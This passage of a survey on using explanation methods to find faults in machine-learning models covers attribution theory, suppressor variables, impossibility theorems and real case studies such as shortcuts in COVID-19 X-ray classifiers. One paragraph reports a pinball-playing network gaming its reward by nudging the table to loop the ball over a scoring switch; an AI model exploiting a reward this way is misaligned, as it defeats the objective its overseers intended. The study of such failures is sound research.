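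The design mismatch column has no "yes" because none of the calculations includes what the user needs. An attribution can list a discharge code among the inputs, but someone has to know that doctors won't have the code in time. A proxy label is even harder to detect, because a model that predicts billing codes well will produce sensible-looking explanations of billing codes.

| Method | Wrong labels | Leaked or spurious feature | Unrepresentative sample | Design mismatch | Reset or frozen weights | Unfamiliar or altered input |
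|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, alone or sorted by SpRAy | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Counterfactual edit | No | Yes, if someone suspects it | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| TCAV | No | Yes, if someone names it | No | No | Partly | No |
| Influence function | Yes, if the errors are exceptions | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Barlow | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
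| Additive model | Partly | Yes, if it has its own column | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Concept bottleneck model | No | Yes, if it forms its own concept | No | No | Partly | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | Yes, if it forms its own feature | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Activation oracle, natural-language autoencoder | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |

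## What theory says an explanation can prove

Suppose a heatmap gives a high score to the corner of a knee X-ray. An engineer might conclude that the model's output depends on the corner, that the corner is correlated with arthritis in the training data, or that the model has learned a shortcut that will fail in other hospitals. Each conclusion needs different evidence. Theoretical work shows that a high score doesn't prove any link between the corner and the disease, and that with some popular methods it may not prove much about the model either.

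### Confounders and suppressors

The hospital tag predicts arthritis because of a confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both a feature and the label. Here the confounder is the patient's hospital, if the data don't record it. A hospital with a joint clinic treats more arthritis patients, and its machine also happens to print a tag. The tag stops predicting arthritis at hospitals that have the clinic or the tag but not both.

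A suppressor is a feature unrelated to the label that a good model still uses to subtract noise from another feature. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods by putting watermarks on photographs. They note that unstable confounding can hurt a model on new data, whereas suppression often helps it.

Take a model that must tell arthritic knees (y = 1) from healthy ones (y = −1) using two brightness measurements. One, x₁, comes from the edge of the joint, where arthritis makes bone denser and therefore whiter. The other, x₂, comes from an empty corner of the image. The exposure s varies from one X-ray to the next, regardless of disease, and brightens the whole picture:

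x₁ = y + s, x₂ = s

A joint brightness of 1 could mean an arthritic knee at exposure 0 or a healthy knee at exposure 2, and the corner brightness distinguishes the two. The model f = x₁ − x₂, which subtracts corner brightness from joint brightness, equals the label y for every image. If the exposure s is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the best classifier is right 69% of the time using only the joint, 50% (chance) using only the corner, and 100% using both.

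*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two features, without the X-rays, and analyzes how various methods behave on a more general version. For an arthritic knee at exposure 2, x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 2, and the scores are as follows.

| Method | Joint (x₁) | Corner (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the weight) | 1 | −1 |
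| Integrated gradients with a zero baseline | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, unknown features filled in from any patient | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, unknown features filled in from matching patients | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Covariance of the feature with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Only the covariance, which measures how much a feature and the output rise and fall together across the dataset, gives the corner a score of zero. LIME and counterfactual explanations also assign importance to the suppressor.

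A spurious feature, such as the hospital tag, is correlated with the label in the training data. The empty corner isn't, but an engineer looking for spurious features will reasonably suspect it when she sees a contribution of −2 there, against 3 for the joint, because an empty corner can't show arthritis. If she removes the corner, accuracy falls from 100% to 69%, in her own hospital and everywhere else. Removing the tag would lower accuracy on the original test set but help in clinics that print no tag. An explanation can show the same contribution in the same place for either feature, even though the right repair is to keep the corner and remove the tag.

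Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't prevent this mistake. If the corner picked up only half the exposure, so that x₂ = s/2, the perfect model would be x₁ − 2x₂, and the corner would have twice the joint's weight. Choosing a readable model doesn't prevent it either. The model x₁ − x₂ is about as readable as a model can be, but its weights suggest that both features contribute equally, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) remarks about the same pair.

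A common check on heatmaps doesn't either. It deletes the highlighted pixels and measures whether the model gets worse. Deleting the corner makes this model worse, so the heatmap passes.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a blood test for diabetes that some patients take after eating breakfast, against their doctor's instructions. Their glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate they ate, plus 40 if they have diabetes, plus some noise. Suppose two patients both have a reading of 133. One ate 20 grams, so a healthy reading would have been about 93, and diabetes is likely. The other ate 120 grams, which would put a healthy person's reading at about 133. For a given reading, a good model therefore counts a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and its Shapley values could lead a reader to think that carbohydrates protect against the disease.

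Photographs probably contain suppressors too. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) suggests that a model can use background lighting to correct an object's brightness. It is unknown how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) says that the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

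### The statistical association property

The same 2021 paper argues that when people hear that a feature is important, they assume it has something to do with the outcome. Wilming and colleagues therefore proposed a minimum requirement for attribution methods, now known as the statistical association property:

if a method gives feature xⱼ a non-zero score, then xⱼ and y are not statistically independent.

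With real data, the score must differ from zero by more than chance. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. The corner's brightness is independent of arthritis, so every method in the table except covariance lacks the property.

The requirement rules out false alarms about suppressors, but it doesn't identify shortcuts. The hospital tag and a narrowed joint are both associated with arthritis, so a method that meets the requirement may highlight both. Telling them apart still requires knowing what causes what.

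The property is also too strict for features that work only in combination. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and y = x₁ × x₂. Neither feature alone helps predict y, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both features a score of zero. Martin and Haufe make this point with features that are 0 or 1, although in that version each feature carries some information by itself, since y must be 0 whenever either feature is 0.

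Their alternative, cc-Shapley, calculates each feature's effect as if an experimenter had set the other features rather than just observed them. Breakfast then gets a score of zero. The calculation requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and one generally can't derive that diagram from observational data alone. An engineer who could draw it for the hospital tag would already know most of what she wanted to learn from the explanation.

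### Stating the question first

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (April 2026 version), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that these problems arise because researchers usually design an algorithm first and then demonstrate it on examples they have picked. The creators of LIME, for instance, never defined which features a correct explanation would highlight, so nobody can check its output against such a definition.

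Haufe and colleagues want researchers to begin by asking users what they need to know and turning that into a formal problem. Researchers would design a method only after that, then analyse it mathematically and test it on artificial data for which they know the right answer. They would consider other qualities, such as robustness, last.

They illustrate the need with three people's questions. A regulator asks whether an applicant's sex unduly affects a hiring model. A doctor asks whether a clinical model relies on confounded features. A developer wants a list of every feature a model uses so she can drop the rest.

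The two-feature model shows why one score can't meet every reader's needs. Here x₂ is the applicant's sex, and x₁ is a test result that differs between the sexes for reasons unrelated to the job. The developer should know that the model gives sex as much weight as the test. The regulator should also know that the output, x₁ − x₂ = y, is statistically independent of sex, because the weight on sex cancels the difference in test results. Someone who saw only the weight might mistake this correction for bias.

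Sarpong and Commey are more permissive. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because methods satisfy different axioms, and they ask researchers to report the assumptions behind their results. Reporting these assumptions would make results easier to compare, but the stricter demand is more useful for finding faults, since integrated gradients satisfies its axioms while assigning a score of −2 to an empty corner.

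### What the impossibility theorems show

The problem with suppressors concerns the link between a feature and the label. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether scores reveal how the model itself behaves. Its theorems cover methods that are both complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. With a linear method, if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the score for x₁ depends only on f₁, x₁ and the baseline values of x₁.

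Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(baseline), whatever the model does between the baseline and x. Suppose x is the brightness of the hospital tag, its baseline is 0 and its actual value is 1. The engineer wants to know whether making the tag slightly dimmer or brighter would change the output.

| Model | Score for the tag | Behaviour near x = 1 |
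|---|---|---|
| f = min(2x, 1) | 1 | Flat |
| f = x | 1 | Rises |
| f = \|x − 0.5\| − 0.5 | 0 | Rises |

Both a flat model and a rising one can produce a score of 1, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that small changes have no effect on the model's output.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens generally, under two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the engineer is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must include models that combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this condition. Then, for any behaviour near x and any score, the family contains a model with exactly that behaviour and score.

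It follows that no rule for reading the scores can beat guessing in the worst case. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting that the output depends on the feature, for the model where detection is hardest. Let specificity be the chance of clearing a model that doesn't depend on it, again for the hardest model. Then, for every rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule guaranteed to catch 90% of dependent models cannot also be guaranteed to clear more than 10% of the others. Flagging 90% of models at random, without using the scores, would do just as well.

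A worst-case theorem does not show whether ordinary training produces such models. To find out, Bilodeau's group trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. In one test, they varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on almost every dataset. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets. The image tests are weaker evidence about hospital tags than the tabular tests are about columns of patient records, because they treated each pixel as a separate feature and a tag covers many pixels.

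Some narrower questions can still be answered. If the model is linear, the scores describe its behaviour exactly. For any model, the gradient correctly shows how a small enough change in one feature affects the output. To test larger changes, an engineer can run the model on many altered inputs if she knows a limit on how fast its output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in the values of ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

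The theorems also don't cover the effect of removing the hospital tag altogether, which matters more here. If the baseline is an image without the tag, that change falls outside the range where the theorems apply. In a model that adds up separate effects, the integrated-gradients score for the tag equals the effect of removing it, but when features interact, the two can differ. In the earlier example of a model that returns the smaller of two features, integrated gradients gave the second feature no credit, yet setting that feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The engineer can avoid this problem with a counterfactual edit that erases the whole tag.

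In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider what a user can rule out about a model's other predictions after seeing one prediction and its explanation. For tabular data, a gradient or a counterfactual rules out nothing if the model could be any differentiable function. SHAP values rule out nothing if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The same is true for any finite number of explanations. This is consistent with the gradient's success on tiny changes, because a gradient gives the slope at one point, and an unrestricted function can do anything a short distance away.

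The same explanations become informative once the user knows that the model is simple, for example a shallow tree or a function with small slopes and little curvature. Engineers seldom have a useful guarantee of such simplicity for a deep network. Günther and colleagues say their negative results may matter less in debugging code than in legal or safety-critical settings, where people expect an explanation to be reliable. Someone debugging can treat a score as a hint and test it.

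### Describing the model instead of the world

Defenders of attribution can reply that the corner's score of −2 is correct, because replacing the corner's brightness with its average, 0, raises the output from 1 to 3. The mistake is to read the score as a fact about arthritis. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right attribution depends on whether a person wants to learn about the model or the data, and tests both uses.

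They trained a classifier to predict which borrowers would default, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk fell far more when the rankings came from the version of SHAP that fills in unknown features from any applicant than when they came from the matching version, which can credit features the model doesn't use.

To test explanations of the world, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug as the summed activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The matching version recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit among correlated genes. They conclude that most applications call for attributions that are true to the model.

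Wilming and colleagues (2021) accept that a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging. They object that the calculation changes the corner but not the joint, whereas exposure changes both in real X-rays. This objection is fair if the aim is to understand the model on ordinary images, but weaker if the aim is to find failures, because faults often change one feature without the other. If a new machine's software blackened the corner of every image, x₂ would always be 0, the model would return x₁, and its accuracy would fall to 69%. The corner's score would have been a good warning of that weakness, though not of a shortcut.

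The reply succeeds when the fault is that the model uses an input it should not depend on at all. A discharge code is not yet available on the second day of a hospital stay, so proof that the model uses it is enough to show a fault, whether the model uses it to predict death or to subtract noise from another input. The same is true of a leaked patient number, or of padding that will change after release. The reply also succeeds in part for reset or frozen weights, because they change what the model computes, and an accurate description of that computation may look odd.

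All of this assumes that the attribution describes the model. This is certain for x₁ − x₂, but Bilodeau's results show that we can't assume it for integrated gradients or SHAP on a deep network, where a direct edit is safer evidence.

For spurious features, the reply only partly helps the engineer. A score can direct her to a feature the model uses, but she must then check whether that feature is associated with the label. She can do this by counting, without an explanation method. The tag is far more common on arthritic knees, whereas the corner's brightness has the same distribution in both groups. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that pass both tests, which would retain the tag and discard the corner. This would also discard features that predict the label only in combination, and someone would still have to judge whether the remaining associations are dependable.

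The reply does not cover faults in the labels or the sample. If the labels are billing codes or are consistently wrong, or if the training data left out a group of patients, the model may have learned exactly what the data contained. An accurate description of the model would then show the engineer nothing wrong.

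## Failures found in real models and datasets

Researchers have used explanations to find faults that nobody had planted. How convincing each case is depends mostly on whether they then tested the explanation. Some edited the suspected cue or tried new inputs, while others had only an explanation that looked plausible.

### A stray phrase in the training data

Tulu-3's developers made the language model by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B further on example prompts and responses. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched 10,000 of those examples for features of the prompts that went with unexpected features of the responses. They ran the text of the examples through a language model other than Tulu-3 and recorded which features of a sparse autoencoder became active. Each of the autoencoder's features has a short description, so this labels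 every text for thousands of topics and styles.

They then scored pairs of features with normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two features occur together than chance predicts:

score(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of examples with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both. The score is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always occur together. Suppose 10% of prompts contain LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas), 2% of responses express hope, and 1.8% of examples have both. If the features were independent, only 0.2% of examples would have both. The actual share is nine times that, so the score is ln 9 / −ln 0.018, or about 0.55. Jiang and colleagues set aside pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet", which have an obvious reason to occur together.

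The search linked mathematics, lists and LaTeX in prompts to "hope" in responses. When Jiang and colleagues read the examples, they found solutions to mathematics problems that included the sentence "I hope it is correct". To check whether Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, they gave it new prompts that varied five features of the originals. It used the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, even in some coding questions, and less often for single-part problems without a character. Meta's own fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that had written the training examples, and they could not tell whether Tulu-3's developers had meant to pass it on. Their case study does not include a repair, but an obvious one would be to delete the sentence from the examples and retrain.

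The new prompts make this a strong case because the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the feature descriptions were accurate. The harm is small, but a user could read the sentence as doubt about a particular answer when it really depends on the form of the question. The researchers also asked a language model to look for correlations in the same data, and it missed this one.

A person still has to check the search results. The autoencoder's 61,521 described features allow about 3.8 billion combinations of a prompt feature with a response feature, and a high score often doesn't indicate a failure. In the Pile, a large public collection of text, the same method paired questions and answers with software because much of the Pile comes from the programming site StackExchange. It also paired biographies with lists of categories because Wikipedia articles contain both.

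### Auditing a dataset before there is a model

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), by a team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, introduces G-AUDIT, a procedure for finding problems in a dataset before training begins. It works on any dataset that has metadata, meaning recorded attributes such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's age. For each attribute, G-AUDIT measures utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well software can recover the attribute from the input itself. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

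As before, the hospital tag appears on 95% of the arthritic knees and 5% of the healthy ones, so knowing whether an image has the tag supplies about 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to determine the diagnosis. The tag's white letters are also easy to detect, so it scores high on both measures. The suppressor from the earlier example, the brightness of an empty corner, is just as easy to detect but supplies 0 bits. The audit would therefore distinguish it from the tag, which attribution scores cannot do. An insurance code might supply a lot of information about the diagnosis but leave no trace in the image, so a model that sees only images could not use it.

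G-AUDIT can only score recorded attributes, and hospitals don't usually record details such as lettering in the corner of an image. Its results are also hypotheses about what a model could learn. The earlier *Data AUDIT* (2023) checked such hypotheses against hundreds of trained models and found that the screening reliably identified artefacts that biased the models but were nearly imperceptible to people. It then applied the method to the existing attributes of a popular collection of skin-lesion images.

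ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that the team behind G-AUDIT hopes developers, healthcare organisations and regulators will use it. G-AUDIT is not strictly an explanation method, because there is no model yet to explain. An engineer who receives a finished model without its training data, as in the knee example, could not run it.

### The watermark on the horses

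Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two classifiers that recognised objects such as horses, cars and trains in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent test scores. LRP heatmaps for horse pictures showed that the network relied mainly on the horse and its rider, whereas the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in that corner, unlike pictures of other objects.

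The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits support the diagnosis better than the heatmap does, and a 2026 experiment with planted watermarks raises doubts about how much the heatmap proves.

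SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, sorted the horse pictures into four groups by the classifier's strategy. The classifier relied on a horse and rider, on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment, on the tag in portrait pictures, or on the tag in landscape pictures. The pictures with the tag formed two groups because shrinking pictures of different shapes to the same size leaves the tagged corner in different positions.

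SpRAy also showed that the aeroplane network relied on padding. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, continuing the sky at the edge of the photograph. The researchers had missed this reliance when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. A highlighted strip of sky around an aeroplane is easier to overlook than highlighted lettering on a horse picture.

### COVID-19 X-rays

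Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that appeared to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built similar networks to find out what they had learned. Following the published work, they took 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a repository of images collected from scientific papers and websites. Their 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single US hospital, so any difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, matched the label perfectly.

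The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the loss. Simpler models did no better on the Spanish images, so the size of the network was not the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal, but the loss remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

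The study used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, to make heatmaps of the cues the networks used. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the markers for the left or right side of the body, arrows left over from journal figures, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm.

A second technique used generative adversarial networks, in which one network alters images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. DeGrave and colleagues trained such networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble X-rays with it, and the reverse. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often had different markers and borders too. The COVID-19 classifiers' predictions reliably changed for these images, which suggests that the alterations included most of the features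 the classifiers used.

The researchers then tested the network with counterfactual edits. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. To control for the effect of pasting in any patch at all, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The new marker raised the log odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only about four of the random swaps raised them more. In another test, the researchers moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images. This raised the log odds by 6.57, again more than almost all the random swaps did.

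DeGrave and colleagues already suspected this failure from how the datasets had been assembled, not from heatmaps, and testing on other hospitals' images confirmed that something was wrong. The explanations added a list of cues to edit. They were also useful because a test at another hospital can miss some shortcuts. For example, the patient's position predicted COVID-19 in both collections, so a network that relied on it could keep part of its score in Spain without recognising the disease.

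Better-matched data did not solve the problem. Networks trained only on X-rays from one region of Spain also did badly elsewhere, perhaps because the images with and without COVID-19 still came from different periods and partly from different hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later audit, used a more specific test. It trained "shortcut detectives", each meant to pick up one kind of cue, and checked whether they could separate COVID-19 images from the rest. It reports that sharpness and contrast were enough to do this in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. The results for those three collections rule out only the cues that the detectives could pick up.

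DeGrave's group recommended training on images collected and processed the same way as in the hospitals that will use the model, and having the model grade visible signs of disease instead of predicting a test result. Probably few patients were at risk. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the published models, though possibly only for research. It quoted DeGrave as saying that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent". Janizek told the school that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after looking at many.

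### Shortcuts in models that others build on

Many developers now start from a general-purpose image model and add a small classifier for their own task. A shortcut in the general model can then pass into everything built on it. In 2025 Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues reported Clever Hans effects in such models even when they were trained without labels, so misleading labels cannot be the only source of shortcuts. They adapted relevance propagation to show which parts of two images made a model treat them as similar, or which parts made an image look abnormal. A model for medical images responded to lettering on X-rays, and a detector of manufacturing defects responded to fine-grained noise. The researchers confirmed the problem by making plausible changes to the data, such as shrinking the images with different software, and measuring the loss in performance.

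Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, searched for shortcuts in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder's weights estimate how strongly each feature drives later ones. The researchers looked for features that had a strong link to a class, such as "freight car", but seldom appeared in pictures of it. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

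They support these two findings by citing an earlier study of ImageNet that found the same pairs with a different method. They did not paste graffiti onto other pictures or remove bird feeders. In a more general check on 50 classes, they replaced the ten features most strongly linked to each class with average values, and the transformer's accuracy fell from 70% to 44%. Replacing random features lowered it only to 66%. The links therefore affect the model's accuracy overall, but the check does not show how many freight cars it would miss without graffiti.

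The method also depends on a good reference collection. On the knee X-rays, the tag would be strongly linked to arthritis and appear in 95% of the arthritic images, so the method would class it as a "causal" concept. To reduce this risk, Chen, Li and Peng combined photographs from three datasets, which an engineer with data from only one hospital could not do. Chen, Li and Peng did not report repairing the two classes, but they tried a repair on a dataset of birds and backgrounds. Switching off background features raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71% and lowered accuracy for landbirds on land from 98% to 95%.

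### Models that answered a different question

The best-known design mismatch in this literature comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One program learned human-readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real because doctors had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to send these patients home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

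The project's neural networks were more accurate than its simpler models, but the team decided not to use them on patients. The team could have removed the asthma rule if they found it in a network, but they worried about similar rules that nobody had noticed. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that was about as accurate as the best alternatives. Its curves showed the same effect for asthma, and a lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Doctors could examine and correct each of these terms.

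The explanation rests on doctors' knowledge of how their hospitals worked, because testing it by experiment would have meant denying intensive care to people with asthma. The fault was that the label recorded deaths under the usual treatment, while the hospital needed to know who would die without it. The records contained no error, and the asthma column was available in time for the prediction. A readable model exposed the mismatch only because its output contradicted something doctors already knew.

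Mitchell and colleagues had a similar experience with their additive model for overshooting tops, which used the brightness, cloud texture and temperature of each spot in a satellite image. They expected bright cloud to count in favour of a top and dark areas to count against it, but the brightness curve had a spike at the dark end. They first thought the model had learned to detect the shadows that tops cast, which would be sensible. When they coloured in the pixels that the spike affected, they found small, low clouds and other dark areas instead. In the training images, those brightness values never occurred in the broad sheet of cloud around a top, so they flattened the spike.

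They also changed the texture curve so that strong texture counted for more and slight texture could count against a top. The table compares the model before and after both edits on 10.7 million pixels from a later year.

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pixels found | 14,959 | 30,755 |
| Labelled pixels missed | 198,196 | 182,400 |
| False alarms | 13,891 | 32,424 |
| Share of labelled pixels found | 7.0% | 14.4% |
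| Share of detections that match a label | 51.9% | 48.7% |

These figures are weak evidence of whether the edits helped, because the labels mark convection, the rising air in a storm, rather than tops. The researchers used radar labels for convection because labelling tops by hand is slow. Every top lies in an area of convection, but most convection has no top. If 30 of 100 labelled pixels belonged to tops, a perfect detector of tops would appear to miss 70. The scores also combine the effects of the two edits, so they don't measure the harm done by the spike.

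Mitchell and colleagues therefore judged the model on individual storms. In one, the edited version kept five clear detections, but it also added three doubtful ones and two errors. In another, it confused tops with other cold cloud features that accompany severe weather. The researchers knew from the start that the label was a proxy, and the curves helped them work around it.

Weather researchers have also found faulty strategies in less readable models. *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2021) describes a deep network that predicted tornadoes partly from radar reflectivity, which measures how strongly rain and hail return the radar beam. The researchers added random noise to the reflectivity image and expected the forecast probability to fall, but it stayed high even when the image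 was mostly noise. This is good evidence that the network did not need a recognisable storm in that image, though it does not show what the network used instead.

A mismatch can also be in the reward. Lapuschkin's group examined a network that had learned to play the video game Atari Pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. The researchers watched the games that had produced these heatmaps and saw the network move the ball to a switch, then nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would register a tilt and end the turn. The heatmaps showed the researchers which games to watch, although anyone who watched a whole game might have noticed the behavior without them.

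### Failures found without explanation methods

In 2019 Marcus Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays to detect fractures and to predict facts about the patient and the hospital. The networks identified the scanner model almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.78 for fractures. Sicker patients and urgent cases often go to particular machines, so the scanner can help predict a fracture.

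To find out how much the fracture network relied on such information, the researchers tested it on patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, sex and other recorded traits. The AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and other details of hospital procedure, it fell to 0.52, little better than guessing. Unlike a heatmap, this matched test measured the size of the problem. It also works for a cue like the scanner, whose effects are probably spread over the whole image. Like G-AUDIT, however, it can cover only recorded variables.

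Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a group at MIT, did not need such a list of variables. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, they questioned the common finding that models which do best on familiar data also do best on new data. This pattern can hold on average even when it fails for most people. Suppose model A is right for 76% of three-quarters of a hospital's patients and for 100% of the rest, while model B is right for 80% of both groups. Model A has the higher average accuracy, 82% against 80%, but is less accurate for three-quarters of the patients.

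Salaudeen and colleagues trained thousands of models on data from one setting, tested them in another, and used an algorithm called OODSelect to find groups of cases in which better models did worse. Jarvis reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second. This ranks the models against one another and does not mean that they misdiagnosed 75% of the patients. Because OODSelect searches for such reversals, 75% is an extreme figure, not a typical one. The researchers excluded the cases that models got wrong most often, so that patients who were hard to diagnose would not account for the result.

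Some of the groups made medical sense. For instance, models with better overall scores did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. OODSelect finds the patients a model gets wrong but not the cue responsible, so an engineer might use it first and then compare heatmaps for those patients with heatmaps for others. It requires data from the second hospital, which the engineer may not have before release.

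Simple comparisons can reveal some failures without any explanation of the model. McGovern and colleagues describe forecasts of sunlight in Oklahoma. Breaking down the errors by place showed that they were larger in the Panhandle, which was underrepresented in the training data. They also reproduce maps in which reports of hail and tornadoes cluster around towns and roads, because somebody has to be there to see the storm. A model trained on these faulty labels could learn to predict where people live.

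### What published cases leave out

These cases show that explanation methods can lead people to faults that nobody planted. They don't show how often a search succeeds, because teams that find nothing rarely publish. Suppose 100 teams each examine a model with a hidden shortcut, 10 of them find it, and only those 10 publish. Readers would see the same 10 successes if only 10 teams had searched and all of them had succeeded.

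Researchers also choose which models to examine. DeGrave and colleagues picked models whose training data practically guaranteed a shortcut. An engineer examining an ordinary model should expect to find failures less often than they did, even with the same tools and skill.

A few published searches found no failures. Besides the three clean collections of COVID-19 images, Mitchell and colleagues mention a study that applied LRP to GREMLIN, a network that estimates radar images from satellite data. The study identified four strategies, all of which seemed meaningful. Such a result is hard to interpret because a search that misses a fault gives the same result as a search of a sound model. Lapuschkin's group would have reported that their aeroplane classifier was sound if they had stopped after inspecting the heatmaps by hand.

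That miss and the language model's failure to notice "I hope it is correct" are known only because a second method later found what the first had missed. Faults that every method missed go unreported until a model fails in use, and perhaps even after that. To count how many faults the methods miss, researchers need models whose faults they already know.

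## Experiments with faults planted in image and audio classifiers

Experimenters who plant a fault know what it is before they run an explanation method. To plant a shortcut, they add a cue such as a hospital tag to the training images of one class. Because they choose where the cue goes, they know which pixels a good explanation of the faulty model should highlight. They can also train a sound model on the same images without the cue. If an explanation of the sound model then marks the tag as important, they can count that as a false alarm. Researchers can seldom do this with case reports, because nobody knows for certain which models are sound.

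A model may not use a cue that experimenters add, so they also need to test the model's behaviour without relying on an explanation method. Even then, they may know only roughly what a correct explanation should show. If a model uses both the tag and the joint, a heatmap that highlights both is correct, but it will score lower under a rule that gives credit only for the tag.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

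In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. To check that the network had learned to use the backgrounds, they tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, and it chose the animal paired with the background 97% of the time. The network could therefore answer from the background alone, although it may still have used the animals when they were present.

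They made heatmaps with 15 attribution methods: LIME, SHAP, seven methods based on gradients, and six that change the rules for passing signals backwards through the network, such as guided backpropagation and versions of LRP. They compared the heatmaps with the correct answer using the structural similarity index, which measures how similar two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. Random noise scored about 0.000003.

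Adebayo's group scored the methods against two versions of the correct explanation, and the results depend on which one is used. The ideal mask gives full importance to the background and none to the animal, and scores against it ranged from 0.06 to 0.70. The weighted mask multiplies the ideal mask by the same method's heatmap of the background without an animal. Scores against it ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, which the group took as evidence that the methods had identified the planted background.

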